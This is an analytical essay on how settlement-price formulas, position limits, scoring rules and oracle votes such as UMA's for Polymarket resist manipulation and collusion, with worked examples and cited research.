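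A trader can get around the cap in the capped formula by splitting her order. If each trade counts for at most 40 units, one trade of 100 units counts as 40, but trades of 40, 40 and 20 count as 100 in total. The best weights for accuracy have the same weakness. Duffie and Dworczak find that the VWAP is the best formula of this type if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting.

A cap can therefore work only if the administrator knows which trades belong to the same trader. Libor's administrator combined each bank's transactions before using them. This would be much harder on a crypto exchange or a blockchain, because one person can trade through many accounts.

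### Mean, median or trimmed mean

Suppose a contract settles on five prices, all 100. If a manipulator moves one of them to 150, the mean rises by 10 and the median, the middle value, doesn't change. If she moves three to 110, the mean rises by only 6 but the median by 10.

Hernando-Veciana judges a formula by the lowest cost at which a manipulator can shift it by a given amount. The illustration below has two kinds of cost: a variable cost equal to the square of the distance the manipulator moves a price, and a fixed cost of 1,000 for each price she moves, however far. The table gives the cheapest way to raise the result by 10.

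| Formula | Variable cost only | Fixed cost only | Both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 500 | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest) | 400 | 2,000 | 3,675 |
| Median | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |

When only the variable cost applies, the mean is hardest to move. The cheapest way to raise it by 10 is to raise all five prices by 10, because the cost rises ever faster with the size of each distortion. Hernando-Veciana's proof uses the fact that this would also raise the median, or any other sensible formula, by 10. So no such formula can cost more to move than the mean, and some cost less.

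When only the fixed cost applies, the manipulator can shift the mean by moving one price a long way, but she has to change three prices to shift the median. When both costs apply, the trimmed mean is harder to move than either the mean or the median.

Hernando-Veciana also derives how much to trim when the prices start out equal and the fixed cost is large enough. Let Δ be the shift the manipulator wants, *k* the fixed cost, *c*(*d*) the variable cost of moving one price by *d*, and *c*′(*d*) the rate at which that cost rises. The formula should drop this share of prices from each end:

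½ × [1 − *c*′(2Δ) / *a*], where *a* = (*k* + *c*(2Δ)) / (2Δ)

In the example, *c*′(20) is 40 and *a* is 1,400/20, or 70. The formula should therefore drop about 21% of the prices from each end.

To use this result, a designer has to guess how far manipulators will try to move the price. The fixed cost matters more for small shifts, so the best formula is close to the median when shifts are small and becomes the mean when they are large enough. The guess is harder for binary contracts, because the shift a manipulator needs depends on how close the price is to the strike.

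The theory helps explain why traditional benchmarks such as Euribor, the euro counterpart of Libor, use a mean or a trimmed mean, while crypto oracles such as MakerDAO and Tellor use medians. On a blockchain, the fixed cost of changing each price at all can outweigh the cost of moving it further. Hong Kong's stock exchange, though a traditional market, has used the median of five prices from the last minute of trading as its closing price, according to *An Explicit Optimal Strategy for Flow Trades at NASDAQ around its Close*.

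### Giving thin moments less weight

The price is easier to move at some moments than at others. Suppose the market in the ten-moment example is thin at one moment, so that each unit traded then moves the price by ten cents instead of one. If the formula weights every moment equally, the trader's profit rises from $2.50 to $4.75, and more than half of it comes from the thin moment. Weighting each moment by the market's depth at that moment reduces her profit to about $2.75.

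Hernando-Veciana reaches the same rule when the variable cost of distorting a price rises faster as the distortion grows, with more weight on prices that are more expensive to distort. When only fixed costs matter, the best formula is a median that gives more weight to prices with a higher fixed cost of manipulation.

Depth is hard to measure, and trading volume is a convenient substitute. *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) models a manipulator with a fixed number of units to buy. Her best strategy is to buy them all in the period with the most weight relative to other traders' volume. If weights are proportional to that volume, all periods are equally good for her. But an actual VWAP also counts her own trades, so she adds weight to the prices she distorts.

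*Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) arrives at the VWAP from a different problem. A client agrees to buy an asset from a dealer at a future benchmark price, as the banks' clients did at the London fix. The dealer profits if the benchmark is above her average cost of buying the asset in the market.

Suppose a trader needs 200 units and can buy them in two periods. Each unit she buys raises that period's price by a tenth of a cent, and other people trade 900 units in each period. If she buys 100 units in each, both prices rise by 10 cents and she breaks even under either benchmark.

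If the dealer buys 50 units early and 150 late, the price rises by 5 cents in the first period and 15 in the second, and her average cost rises by 12.5 cents. A client who pays the closing price pays 15 cents extra, so she makes 2.5 cents a unit. The VWAP, which includes everyone else's trades, rises by only 10.25 cents, so she loses 2.25 cents a unit if the client pays that instead.

Baldauf and colleagues show that a contract at the closing price is almost never the best one for the client. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is best if price impact is temporary and the dealer can forecast trading volumes. But they acknowledge that their model leaves out dealers who hold other contracts tied to the benchmark, and holding such contracts is the main reason to push a settlement price.

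Some evidence suggests that averaging works in practice. Baldauf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang, which examined notes that pay according to a share price. Issuers seemed to manipulate the share price more when the notes were priced at the close than at the daily VWAP. On Polymarket, late trades stopped deciding outcomes after the switch to a 60-second average, although other things may have contributed.

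A short window may not be enough, though. U.S. crude oil futures settle on the VWAP of the last two minutes before the close, and the CFTC has brought cases against Optiver and SHK Management for this kind of manipulation. The administrators of the London currency fix widened its window from one minute to five in 2015. Baldauf and colleagues suggest that if the currency market resembles their model, the fix should use an even wider window and take volume into account.

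The best weights change if part of each trade's effect on the price is permanent, because a dealer who buys early then raises every later price, including those that determine what the client pays her. Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2024), in *Block Trade Contracting*, find that the client should put extra weight on the first and last prices and weight the rest equally. The extra weight on the last price discourages the dealer from buying too early. The first price gets extra weight because prices are lower before most of her purchases.

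By their rough calculation, these weights would lower the client's trading costs by 9.8% compared with an equally weighted average and by 40.1% compared with the closing price. The weights might not suit a settlement rule, because a trader with contracts could focus on moving the price at one of the two heavily weighted moments.

### Position limits

An exchange can also limit how many contracts a trader may hold. Halving a trader's position cuts her maximum profit from a push by three quarters. Limits work well with averaging and fees. With the 20-cent fee, the trader in the averaging example needs more than 20 contracts to profit from a push if settlement uses a single price, and more than 200 if it averages prices from ten moments.

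Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash-settled derivative contracts*, propose limiting the positions that traders carry into final settlement when surveillance can't prevent manipulation. Such a limit can still let traders hold larger positions earlier. It also addresses volatility that arises without manipulation. Hedgers who sell their hedges at settlement can make the underlying price more volatile, because the contract compensates them for a bad price, so they have little reason to trade carefully.

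Zhang said in Chicago Booth Review's *How Manipulation Index Could Prevent Derivatives Fraud* that regulators "don't know how large a trader's contract positions can be" before the incentive to manipulate becomes too strong. The right limit depends on the depth of the underlying market, so one dollar limit for every contract will be too strict for some assets and too loose for others.

Cornerstone Research's *Event Contracts* (2025) lists position limits of $25,000 at Kalshi and CME and $250,000 at two smaller U.S. exchanges, Nadex and ForecastEx. Even the lower limit would probably have stopped few of the suspected pushes on Polymarket, where the labeled wallets together made about $5,100 in an average suspect round. A trader with several accounts can also evade a limit, and a coalition can divide the contracts among its members. Support for position limits comes more from models like these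 than from measurements of what happened after an exchange introduced one.

### Random closing times

Some stock exchanges end their closing auctions at a random moment so that traders can't time a last-second order. A settlement rule could similarly use the price at a random moment.

Settling at a randomly chosen moment gives the same protection as averaging against a trader who cares only about her expected profit. Suppose the exchange will choose one of ten moments at random. A push at any one of them has a one-in-ten chance of counting in full, whereas under averaging it would certainly count for a tenth. Her best plan is still to buy 5 units at every moment and make $2.50. She takes on no extra risk, because her buying raises the price by 5 cents whichever moment the exchange chooses.

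Random timing shares averaging's main weakness, since a push that lasts through the window affects whichever price the exchange uses. A single random price is also noisier than an average of ten, and anyone who learns the chosen moment in advance can push at that moment alone.

Evidence that random timing reduces manipulation of settlement prices is hard to find. Hernando-Veciana treats the sampled prices as given and leaves the choice of when to sample them to future research.

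### The cost of a long window

A longer window makes the settlement price harder to push but also less current. If news raises the price by $10 halfway through the window, the average rises by only $5. Baldauf and colleagues note that this can make a benchmark less useful to people who want it to reflect the latest information.

Averaging also makes hedging harder. If a contract settles on the closing price, a dealer who has sold contracts on 100 units and holds 100 units as a hedge can sell all 100 units at the close. If it settles on the average of ten prices, she has to sell 10 units at each of those prices to match it. A fund that needs protection against the closing price is still exposed to the difference between that price and the average.

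Volume weights also make a settlement price harder to move, because nobody knows them until the window has closed. Mitra points out that a trader can match a benchmark exactly if its weights are fixed in advance, but not if they depend on future volumes. A designer therefore has to choose between a benchmark that honest traders can easily match and one that better resists manipulation.

A short contract limits how long the averaging window can be. If an asset's price moves at random, the gap between its final price and its average over a window is typically about 58% of its move over that window. Bitcoin typically moved by 0.066% in one of Polymarket's five-minute rounds, so a one-minute average would typically differ from the final price by about 0.017%. An average over the whole round would typically differ by about 0.038%, which is more than half of the typical move the contract is supposed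 to measure.

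## What can a market's rules do against traders who act together?

Averaging the settlement price makes manipulation less profitable for a lone trader, but a coalition can recover the lost profit. In the earlier example, a trader with 100 contracts makes $25 if the contracts settle on one price and $2.50 if they settle on the average of ten. If ten such traders form a coalition, they hold 1,000 contracts between them. They buy 50 units at each of the ten moments, which raises the average by 50 cents and makes them $250, or $25 each. In general, *n* traders with *q* contracts each make λ*nq*²/(4*T*) apiece when the contracts settle on the average of *T* prices. When the coalition has as many members as there are prices, each member makes as much as a lone trader would if the contracts settled on one price.

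If the ten traders acted separately, they would raise the average by only 9 cents and make about $8.26 each. The exchange would have to average a hundred prices to limit a coalition of ten to $2.50 per member.

Auctions have the same weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder acting alone does best to bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If the item is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Beth, Ann wins and pays 8. If Beth stays out, Ann pays nothing, or the seller's minimum price if there is one. Beth would have lost anyway, so she gains from any share of the savings that Ann gives her. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) makes the general point that a cartel whose members can coordinate and pay each other behaves, in a sense, like a single bidder.

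### Forecasters who report the same number

Some organizations pay people for forecasts. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. One example is the quadratic score, 1 − (outcome − report)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose Ann thinks an event has a 20% chance and Beth thinks 60%. The table shows their combined payment.

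| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports 0.2, Beth reports 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Both report 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.68 |

If the two forecasters both report the average of their forecasts, together they gain 0.08 whatever happens. The quadratic score's penalty grows with the square of the error, so two medium errors draw a smaller total penalty than a small one and a large one. Doubling the disagreement quadruples the gain. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that forecasters who disagree about a yes-or-no event can guarantee themselves such a gain under any strictly proper rule.

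The sponsor pays more and learns less, since two people who disagree appear to agree. (A sponsor who only wants the average loses no information in this example.) Chun and Shachter point out that a website that knows nothing about the event could exploit this by making its customers into a coalition without their knowledge. It would collect their forecasts, submit the average for all of them, pay them what their own forecasts would have earned and keep the difference.

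A sponsor can cap its own costs by making forecasters compete for a fixed pot, but a coalition then gains at the expense of everyone outside it. When there are many forecasters, the coalition gains most if its members place half of the wagers.

### Paying only for improvement

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, published in 2003, pays each trader the score of her report minus the score of the previous report. Suppose the last report was 0.5, and Ann reports 0.2 and then Beth reports 0.6. Ann's score is added to her own payment and subtracted from Beth's, so it cancels out of their total. Together they earn the score of 0.6 minus the score of 0.5, whatever Ann reported.

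Agreeing on 0.4 therefore no longer guarantees a gain. Compared with honest reports, it earns the traders 0.20 more if the event doesn't happen and 0.20 less if it does.

Chun and Shachter show that the certain gain can return if outsiders trade in between. If an outsider moves the report back to 0.5 after Ann's turn, her score no longer cancels, and the pair can gain 0.08 again by both reporting 0.4. The proof assumes that the outsiders' reports don't depend on the coalition's, which Chun and Shachter admit is a strong condition. An outsider who sees Ann report 0.2 would normally take that into account.

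A single trader can still profit by bluffing. Suppose Ann knows that the event will happen and the last report is 0.5. If she reports 1, she earns 0.25. If she reports 0.3 instead, she loses 0.24. But if Beth believes her and lowers the report to 0.2, Ann can then report 1 and earn 0.64, for a net gain of 0.40. Beth loses 0.15. Ann's risk is that someone else who knows the truth corrects the report before she does.

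A trader can also earn more by waiting. Suppose an event happens only if two coins both landed heads, and Ann and Beth have each seen one of them. The last report is 0.25. If Ann has seen heads and goes first, she reports 0.5 and expects to earn 0.0625. If she lets Beth go first, she expects to earn twice as much, because half the time Beth will report 0.5 and Ann can then raise the report to 1.

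In 2010, Yiling Chen and co-authors analysed such strategies for a logarithmic version of the rule and found that bluffing and delay depend on how the traders' information is related. Honest reporting at the first opportunity is an equilibrium if each trader has a separate noisy clue to the same outcome, but not if the pieces of information are unrelated until somebody combines them, like the two coins. They proposed shrinking the payments over time, which makes bluffing and waiting less attractive.

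All of these rules assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome. A trader able to push Bitcoin over a strike could forecast that it will end above the strike and then make the forecast come true.

### A rule that no coalition can beat for certain

In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found a strictly proper rule that prevents forecasters from making a guaranteed gain by colluding. Chun and Shachter had thought such a rule unlikely to exist. With two forecasters, it is enough to pay each her own score minus the other's. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't increase their total by colluding.

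With more forecasters, the rule must also stop smaller groups from profiting at the others' expense. For *m* forecasters, Neyman and Roughgarden take each one's quadratic score, subtract (*m* − 1)² times the score of the others' average report, and add a term proportional to the probability the others gave the actual outcome. A coalition's total payment then depends only on the average of its members' reports, and any change to that average lowers the total for at least one outcome.

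This rules out a guaranteed gain but still allows a favorable bet. Suppose that, of three forecasters, Ann and Beth believe an event has an 80% chance and the third reports 50%. The calculation below uses Neyman and Roughgarden's formula without the added term, which they say can be left out if nobody reports exactly 0 or 1. In their version, a single score runs from −1 to 1.

If Ann and Beth both believe an event has an 80% chance but report 10% to the sponsor instead, each gains 1.40 if the event happens and loses 1.40 if it doesn't, so each expects to gain 0.84. The rule subtracts four times the score of the others' average forecast, so each benefits more from her partner's bad forecast than she loses from her own.

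Neyman and Roughgarden recognized that a coalition might still raise its expected payment and asked whether any strictly proper rule could prevent that too. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) takes up their question and confirms that the Neyman–Roughgarden rule does not prevent such gains. That rule also becomes harder to use as the group grows. With ten forecasters, the multiplier is 81, so a forecaster's payment depends far more on the others' accuracy than on her own.

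### What no rule can do

Economists studying public decisions had already shown that some goals cannot be achieved. Suppose a town asks residents what a new park is worth to them, counting losses as negative, and builds it if the answers add up to zero or more. If a resident's answer changes the decision, the town charges that resident the net loss the change causes everyone else. Under this rule, an example of a Groves mechanism, each resident acting alone does best to tell the truth.

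*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) gives an example with three people who value a proposed town park at −3, +1 and +1. If they answer honestly, the total is −1 and the town doesn't build the park. If the two supporters each claim +3, the total is +3 and the town builds it. Neither supporter pays anything, because the town would have built the park even without her own answer. But the supporters risk a loss. If the opponent had answered −5, the town would still have built the park, and each supporter would have paid 2 for something worth 1 to her.

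Green and Laffont prove that no rule can always make the right decision, make honesty the best policy for each individual and stop coalitions from gaining. This holds even if only coalitions of one particular size can form. The proof starts from their earlier result that only a Groves mechanism meets the first two requirements. To deter a pair, the town would have to treat it like one large resident, so the pair's combined payments would have to follow the Groves formula for a single resident. But each member's payment depends on everyone else's answers, so the combined payments count the outsiders' answers twice. No adjustment to the formula can correct this for every set of answers. If the town knew who belonged to which coalition, it could treat each coalition as a single resident, which would solve the problem.

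Small coalitions matter less in a large population because they seldom change the result. Green and Laffont assume that people's values follow a normal distribution and consider coalitions much smaller than the square root of the population. As the population grows, the chance that any such coalition can gain more than a given amount per member falls to zero. This result offers little reassurance about a contract that settles on a few seconds of trading, because one large order in that time can decide the outcome.

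Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, study selling rules under which no two buyers can increase their combined profit by lying, even if they can pay each other. The only such rules offer each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. These prices also prevent larger groups from gaining by lying.

To see why, suppose that Beth would gain if Ann raised her bid from $0 to $10, and that this would take Ann's chance of winning from 0 to 1. Divide the raise into 100 steps of 10 cents. At each step, Beth's gain can't exceed Ann's loss, or the two would collude. Ann's loss is at most 10 cents times the increase in her chance of winning. Those increases add up to 1 over all 100 steps, so Beth can gain at most 10 cents in total. With a million steps, the limit is a thousandth of a cent. Beth's gain must therefore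 be zero, so Ann's bid can't affect Beth at all.

A seller who posts prices can lose revenue by not using the information that bids could reveal. Suppose a seller with unlimited copies of a product knows only that each buyer values a copy at between $1 and $100. Goldberg and Hartline show that, in the worst case, any posted-price rule earns at most about 22% of what the best single price would have earned in hindsight.

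The theorem is about sales, but its reasoning applies by analogy to settlement rules. If one holder's trades can affect another's payout, the two may gain by acting together.

Goldberg and Hartline also propose a weaker guarantee, that a small coalition will usually be unable to gain. The seller bases its prices on a summary of all the bids and uses randomness to make the summary less precise, so that a few false bids rarely change it. A settlement rule could imitate this by rounding the price to the nearest dollar on a randomly shifted grid. A 5-cent push would then change the result only one time in twenty, but when it did, the result would move by a whole dollar. The expected gain would be the same as without rounding, so the rounding would deter only traders who dislike risk.

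It might help to assume that colluders can't fully trust one another. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) consider only collusion that every participant has an interest in joining and carrying out honestly. They study blockchain fees, where the party running the auction may collude with a bidder. For a single bidder, the solution is again a posted price that isn't too high.

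On a blockchain, users bid for space in the next block, and a miner decides which transactions to include. In *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung and Shi (2021) look for a fee rule that makes honest bidding best for each user and prevents the miner and any one user from gaining by a private deal. They show that when block space is limited, the only such rule includes no transactions and pays the miner nothing.

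The proof uses an idea similar to Goldberg and Hartline's. If a user's bid affected the miner's income, the two could profit by agreeing to change the bid. The miner's income therefore can't depend on the bids, and since it is zero when everyone bids zero, it must always be zero. But when more users want space than the block can hold, somebody left out would pay the miner to take another user's place. The miner earns nothing from the honest block, so it has no reason to refuse.

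*Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* (2022) notes that the zero-income result assumes users know one another's bids. Chung and Shi themselves avoid this result by assuming that bidding more than a transaction is worth carries a cost even if the transaction isn't included in a block.

### Charging the group a fixed amount

A market's rules can also let the group collude but leave it nothing to gain by doing so. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, call this "selling the firm to the coalition".

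In one example, a buyer wants a job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The low bidder does the job and receives the amount of the higher bid. The buyer pays 2/3 on average without collusion, but pays 1 if the suppliers collude by having the more expensive one bid 1.

In Che and Kim's design, the buyer instead pays the losing supplier a fixed 2/3, and the loser must then pay the winner the amount the winner bid. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the suppliers bid 0.6 and 0.7. The first does the job for 0.6 and makes 0.3, while the second keeps about 0.07. Their combined profit is 2/3 minus the lower cost, and they can't increase it by colluding because the buyer's payment is fixed and the cheaper supplier already does the job.

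The buyer's best rule is often less efficient than this one. A seller, for example, may set a minimum price and sometimes fail to sell to somebody who wants the item. A coalition that pays the seller a fixed amount would like to eliminate this waste and keep the gain. Che and Kim show that it can't if its members hide information from each other, because it would have to pay them more for honest information than it would gain. When each member's information is unrelated to the others', the buyer can therefore do as well with collusion as without it.

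This protection depends on the coalition lacking information about its own members. A firm that runs several trading programs can read all of their data, so the general result would not apply to it. The two-supplier example would still work against such a firm, because in that example there is no waste to undo.

Che and Kim built on work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. According to Che and Kim, *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) showed that preventing collusion costs nothing when two agents' information is unrelated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) showed that it does have a cost when the information is related. Normally, a buyer can check one supplier's claim against another's, but colluding suppliers can make their claims match. Che and Kim show that this cost usually disappears with three or more agents.

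The results also assume that the agents don't mind risk. Both suppliers in the example lose money when their costs are 0.90 and 0.95, and a supplier short of cash might refuse to take that chance. The results further assume that the suppliers must agree to take part before they can collude. If they could compare costs first, they would stay away whenever both costs were above 2/3, which happens one time in nine. Che and Kim relax this assumption about timing in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006). They find that the seller can still do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder is honest or if there are several rival rings. Otherwise, the best auction may sometimes have to refuse to sell to any member of the ring.

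Contracts on a settlement price already have half of what Che and Kim's method needs. Every "Up" contract that pays $1 has a matching "Down" contract that pays nothing, so a coalition of *all* the holders would gain nothing by pushing the price. But a coalition on one side can take money from the other. Che and Kim's method can often protect outsiders from such a group, but the designer must know two of its members and make those two bear the risk in everybody else's payments. An exchange would rarely know which two traders to choose, and few traders would accept such terms.

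### One trader with many names

A single trader can imitate a coalition by opening several accounts. Suppose an auctioneer sells two items and charges each winner what the other bidders lose because that winner took part. The pair is worth 10 to Carl and 8 to Beth, and one item alone is worth nothing to Carl. If both bid honestly, Carl wins and pays 8.

Now suppose Beth bids under two names, each offering 10 for a different item. The auctioneer accepts both bids because together they are worth 20, more than Carl's 10. If either name were removed, the best outcome for the remaining bidders would still be worth 10, the same as the value the other name already gets, so neither name pays anything and Beth gets both items for free. If she had bid 20 for the pair under one name, she would have paid 10.

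Makoto Yokoo and co-authors call this trick false-name bidding. In 2004, they proved that no auction of several items can both be immune to it and always give the items to the people who value them most.

Many agents run by one operator form a more dangerous coalition than Ann and Beth. The agents have no reason to free-ride, cheat or hide information from each other, so measures that make partners distrust each other are useless against them. They also don't need to exchange messages that an investigator might find.

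Some rules hold up better than others when one trader uses several accounts. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the report from 0.5 to 0.7 earns the same whether she does it in one step or in two from different accounts. But if a sponsor pays each forecaster separately, a second account doubles the trader's income.

### Making a coalition harder to hold together

When the traders really are separate, a market can try to make cooperation less stable. Noise in the settlement price was enough to break up Ann and Beth's partnership, and an exchange can add to traders' uncertainty by not publishing who traded.

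In 2013, Libor's publisher began withholding the banks' individual submissions for three months. In the yen case, a trader had been able to check by the next day which banks had kept their promises. The regulator should still see every submission immediately, because secrecy can also protect a manipulator.

Hiding bids could also weaken the impossibility result for blockchain fees. In *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022), Elaine Shi, Hao Chung and Ke Wu note that the original definition lets the miner and its partners see all other bids before deciding how to cheat. They look for weaker assumptions that would allow a better fee rule.

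The Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' study and the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study competed more when the researchers withheld price information, although none of these agents were trying to move a settlement price.

A market can also make it easier for outsiders to trade against a push. Suppose some traders without contracts foresee what Ann and Beth will do, so they sell the underlying at the raised price and buy it back later, as Beth did in an earlier example. The table extends the calculation from that example, again ignoring fees.

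| Outsiders | Price rise from a joint push | Ann and Beth each earn jointly | Each earns separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $44.44 |
| 1 | $0.67 | $22.22 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $0.40 | $8.00 | $11.11 |
| 9 | $0.18 | $1.65 | $2.78 |

Ann and Beth are better off acting separately if even one other trader stays outside their coalition. Together they buy more, but the outsider responds by selling more and takes most of the benefit. Larger coalitions can withstand more outsiders. Ten traders with 100 contracts each would still gain by joining forces against two outsiders, but not against three.

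These outsiders know how many contracts Ann and Beth hold and which way they will push. Real traders would have to guess both within seconds, and would lose money if they mistook an informed buyer for a manipulator. An exchange could help by publishing the combined position of its largest holders before settlement while keeping individual trades secret. It would also have to watch the outsiders, since they might buy contracts and join the push.

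Rewards for informers turn coalition members against each other. The CFTC pays informers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a large penalty. Suppose Ann values each round at 99% of the one before. Her future profit from the joint push is then worth $4,950, which she would lose if her report ended all pushing. If the penalty equalled the pair's combined future profit of $9,900, a 30% reward would be $2,970, too little to tempt her. In a coalition of ten, each member expects $24,750 in future profit, but 30% of the group's total would be $74,250. The same percentage therefore threatens large coalitions more than small ones.

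Maria Bigoni and co-authors tested rewards for informing on a cartel in a laboratory experiment with people, published in 2012. Fines alone led to fewer cartels but higher prices in the ones that formed. When informers could earn a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

Trading programs would probably respond differently, because a reinforcement-learning trader can't report its partners unless its designer made reporting one of its actions. If the collusion is tacit, there may also be no agreement to report. The people who work with the program are more likely to inform. An engineer might notice that her firm's software makes money by pushing the settlement price together with a rival's software, and she could report this even if nobody at either firm planned it.

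## What if traders can influence whoever decides the outcome?

Averaging a price can't protect a contract that depends on somebody's ruling. Kalshi rules on its own contracts. Polymarket leaves its most contested ones to UMA, a separate crypto project whose token holders vote on the answer. Most of the voters are anonymous, and nothing stops them from holding contracts on the outcomes they vote on.

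### How a disputed contract settles

The procedure, as Polymarket and UMA's *DVM 2.0* describe it, runs as follows:

1. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose a ruling and post a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the ruling stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If somebody challenges that too, the case goes to UMA's token holders, who debate it for a day or two on the chat service Discord.
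4. Over about 48 hours, the holders vote with tokens they have staked, meaning locked up with UMA. Each token counts as one vote. Votes stay encrypted until everybody has cast them.
5. A ruling needs at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to agree. Otherwise the holders vote again.
6. Voters on the losing side, and those who didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the winning side. When UMA introduced this penalty in 2023, it was 0.1% of the stake per vote.

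Only 0.2% of contracts get this far, a Polymarket spokeswoman said in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. But disputes are becoming more common. According to XTB's *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, 230 contracts went through the process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and traders had exchanged more than $1 billion on them.

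### Why voters might agree on a false answer

Suppose Ann has staked 10,000 tokens worth 50 cents each, or $5,000 in total. Voting with the minority costs her $5, so she saves $5 by voting the way she expects the others to vote, whether that is for the truth or for a falsehood. A unanimous true vote and a unanimous false vote are therefore both Nash equilibria.

The truth has an advantage because voters who look at the same facts can expect one another to reach the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives two more reasons for optimism. Bystanders can buy tokens and vote against an attacker to collect the penalties, and every token holder loses if people stop trusting UMA.

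The first of these is weak at the penalty UMA set at launch. An attacker who staked 5 million tokens and lost the vote would forfeit about $2,500, which the whole winning side would share. UMA's security depends mainly on the second.

### When corrupting the vote pays

Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $10 million. Attackers need 65% of those tokens, or 13 million worth $6.5 million, to be sure of a false ruling. They also buy 5 million contracts on the false outcome at 5 cents each, for $250,000. If the attackers win the vote, the contracts pay them $5 million, and they pay no penalty because they voted with the majority.

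The attackers' tokens may fall in value once people see what happened. If the price halves, they lose $3.25 million on the tokens but still make $1.5 million overall. If the tokens become worthless, they lose $1.75 million overall. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* relies on the tokens becoming worthless, though it acknowledges that attackers could probably sell them for something. To make selling harder, UMA introduced a seven-day wait for withdrawing staked tokens.

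Attackers can risk much less if other voters follow them. If they own only 4 million tokens and persuade the other voters they need for a majority that the false answer will win, they lose $1 million when the token price halves, and they make $3.75 million.

In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket contracts, the possible gain from an attack exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They measured the gain by the value of all outstanding contracts, which is a worst case because attackers would seldom own every contract on one side. The count may still be too low, because UMA's voters often settle several disputes at once. Attackers who control a vote could therefore overturn several contracts and suffer only one fall in the token's price.

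### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a cheaper attack. The attacker promises to pay people who vote for the falsehood, but only if the truth wins. Suppose the attacker promises Ann $10. The table shows what Ann gains or loses, excluding her small share of other voters' penalties.

| | Truth wins | Falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
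| Ann votes for the truth | $0 | −$5 |
| Ann votes for the falsehood | $5 | $0 |

Ann ends up $5 better off by voting for the falsehood, however the others vote. If all the voters reason this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. To make the same promise for all 20 million tokens, the attacker would have to set aside at most $20,000.

A small holder can ignore the token's price when she votes, because her vote almost never decides the result, but someone with 2 million tokens has to consider it, since she would lose $500,000 if the price halved. The cheap bribe therefore works less well when a few people hold most of the tokens, though those few can more easily make a deal with the attacker or with each other.

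UMA's tokens are concentrated. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. XTB reports that nine wallets cast about half of all tokens voted over three years, nearly always agreed with each other and almost always won. A cartel could produce that record, but so could honest voters ruling on mostly clear questions.

### Three disputes

The most widely criticized ruling concerned a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a U.S. minerals deal before April 2025. The contract had drawn about $7 million in trades. On 24 and 25 March the implied chance of "Yes" jumped from 9% to 100%, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), and the contract settled as Yes although Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against users' expectations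 but gave no refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Many users blamed one large token holder. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a CoinDesk report, identified a voter with about 1.3 million tokens who had voted Yes. UMA estimated that 18 to 20 million tokens took part in a typical vote before 2023. This voter held only about 7% of that amount and so could not have won alone. CoinDesk found little sign that anyone had made much money.

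Astral Codex Ten gives a different account, in which a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. They then flooded the discussion with the argument that an apparent agreement in February had counted. If this is right, the attackers won mostly by persuading other voters, which is the cheaper kind of attack.

The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes involved far more money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume at over $200 million. The contract would pay out if the Ukrainian president appeared in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters changed their minds several times before settling on No in July. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

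None of the published accounts establishes that large voters held No contracts. Evidence of their holdings might not reveal their motives, because the case was ambiguous enough that a voter who backed her own contracts could also have believed that he wasn't wearing a suit.

The evidence about voters' holdings is better for a $12 million contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that two UMA voters held "No" contracts and voted "No".

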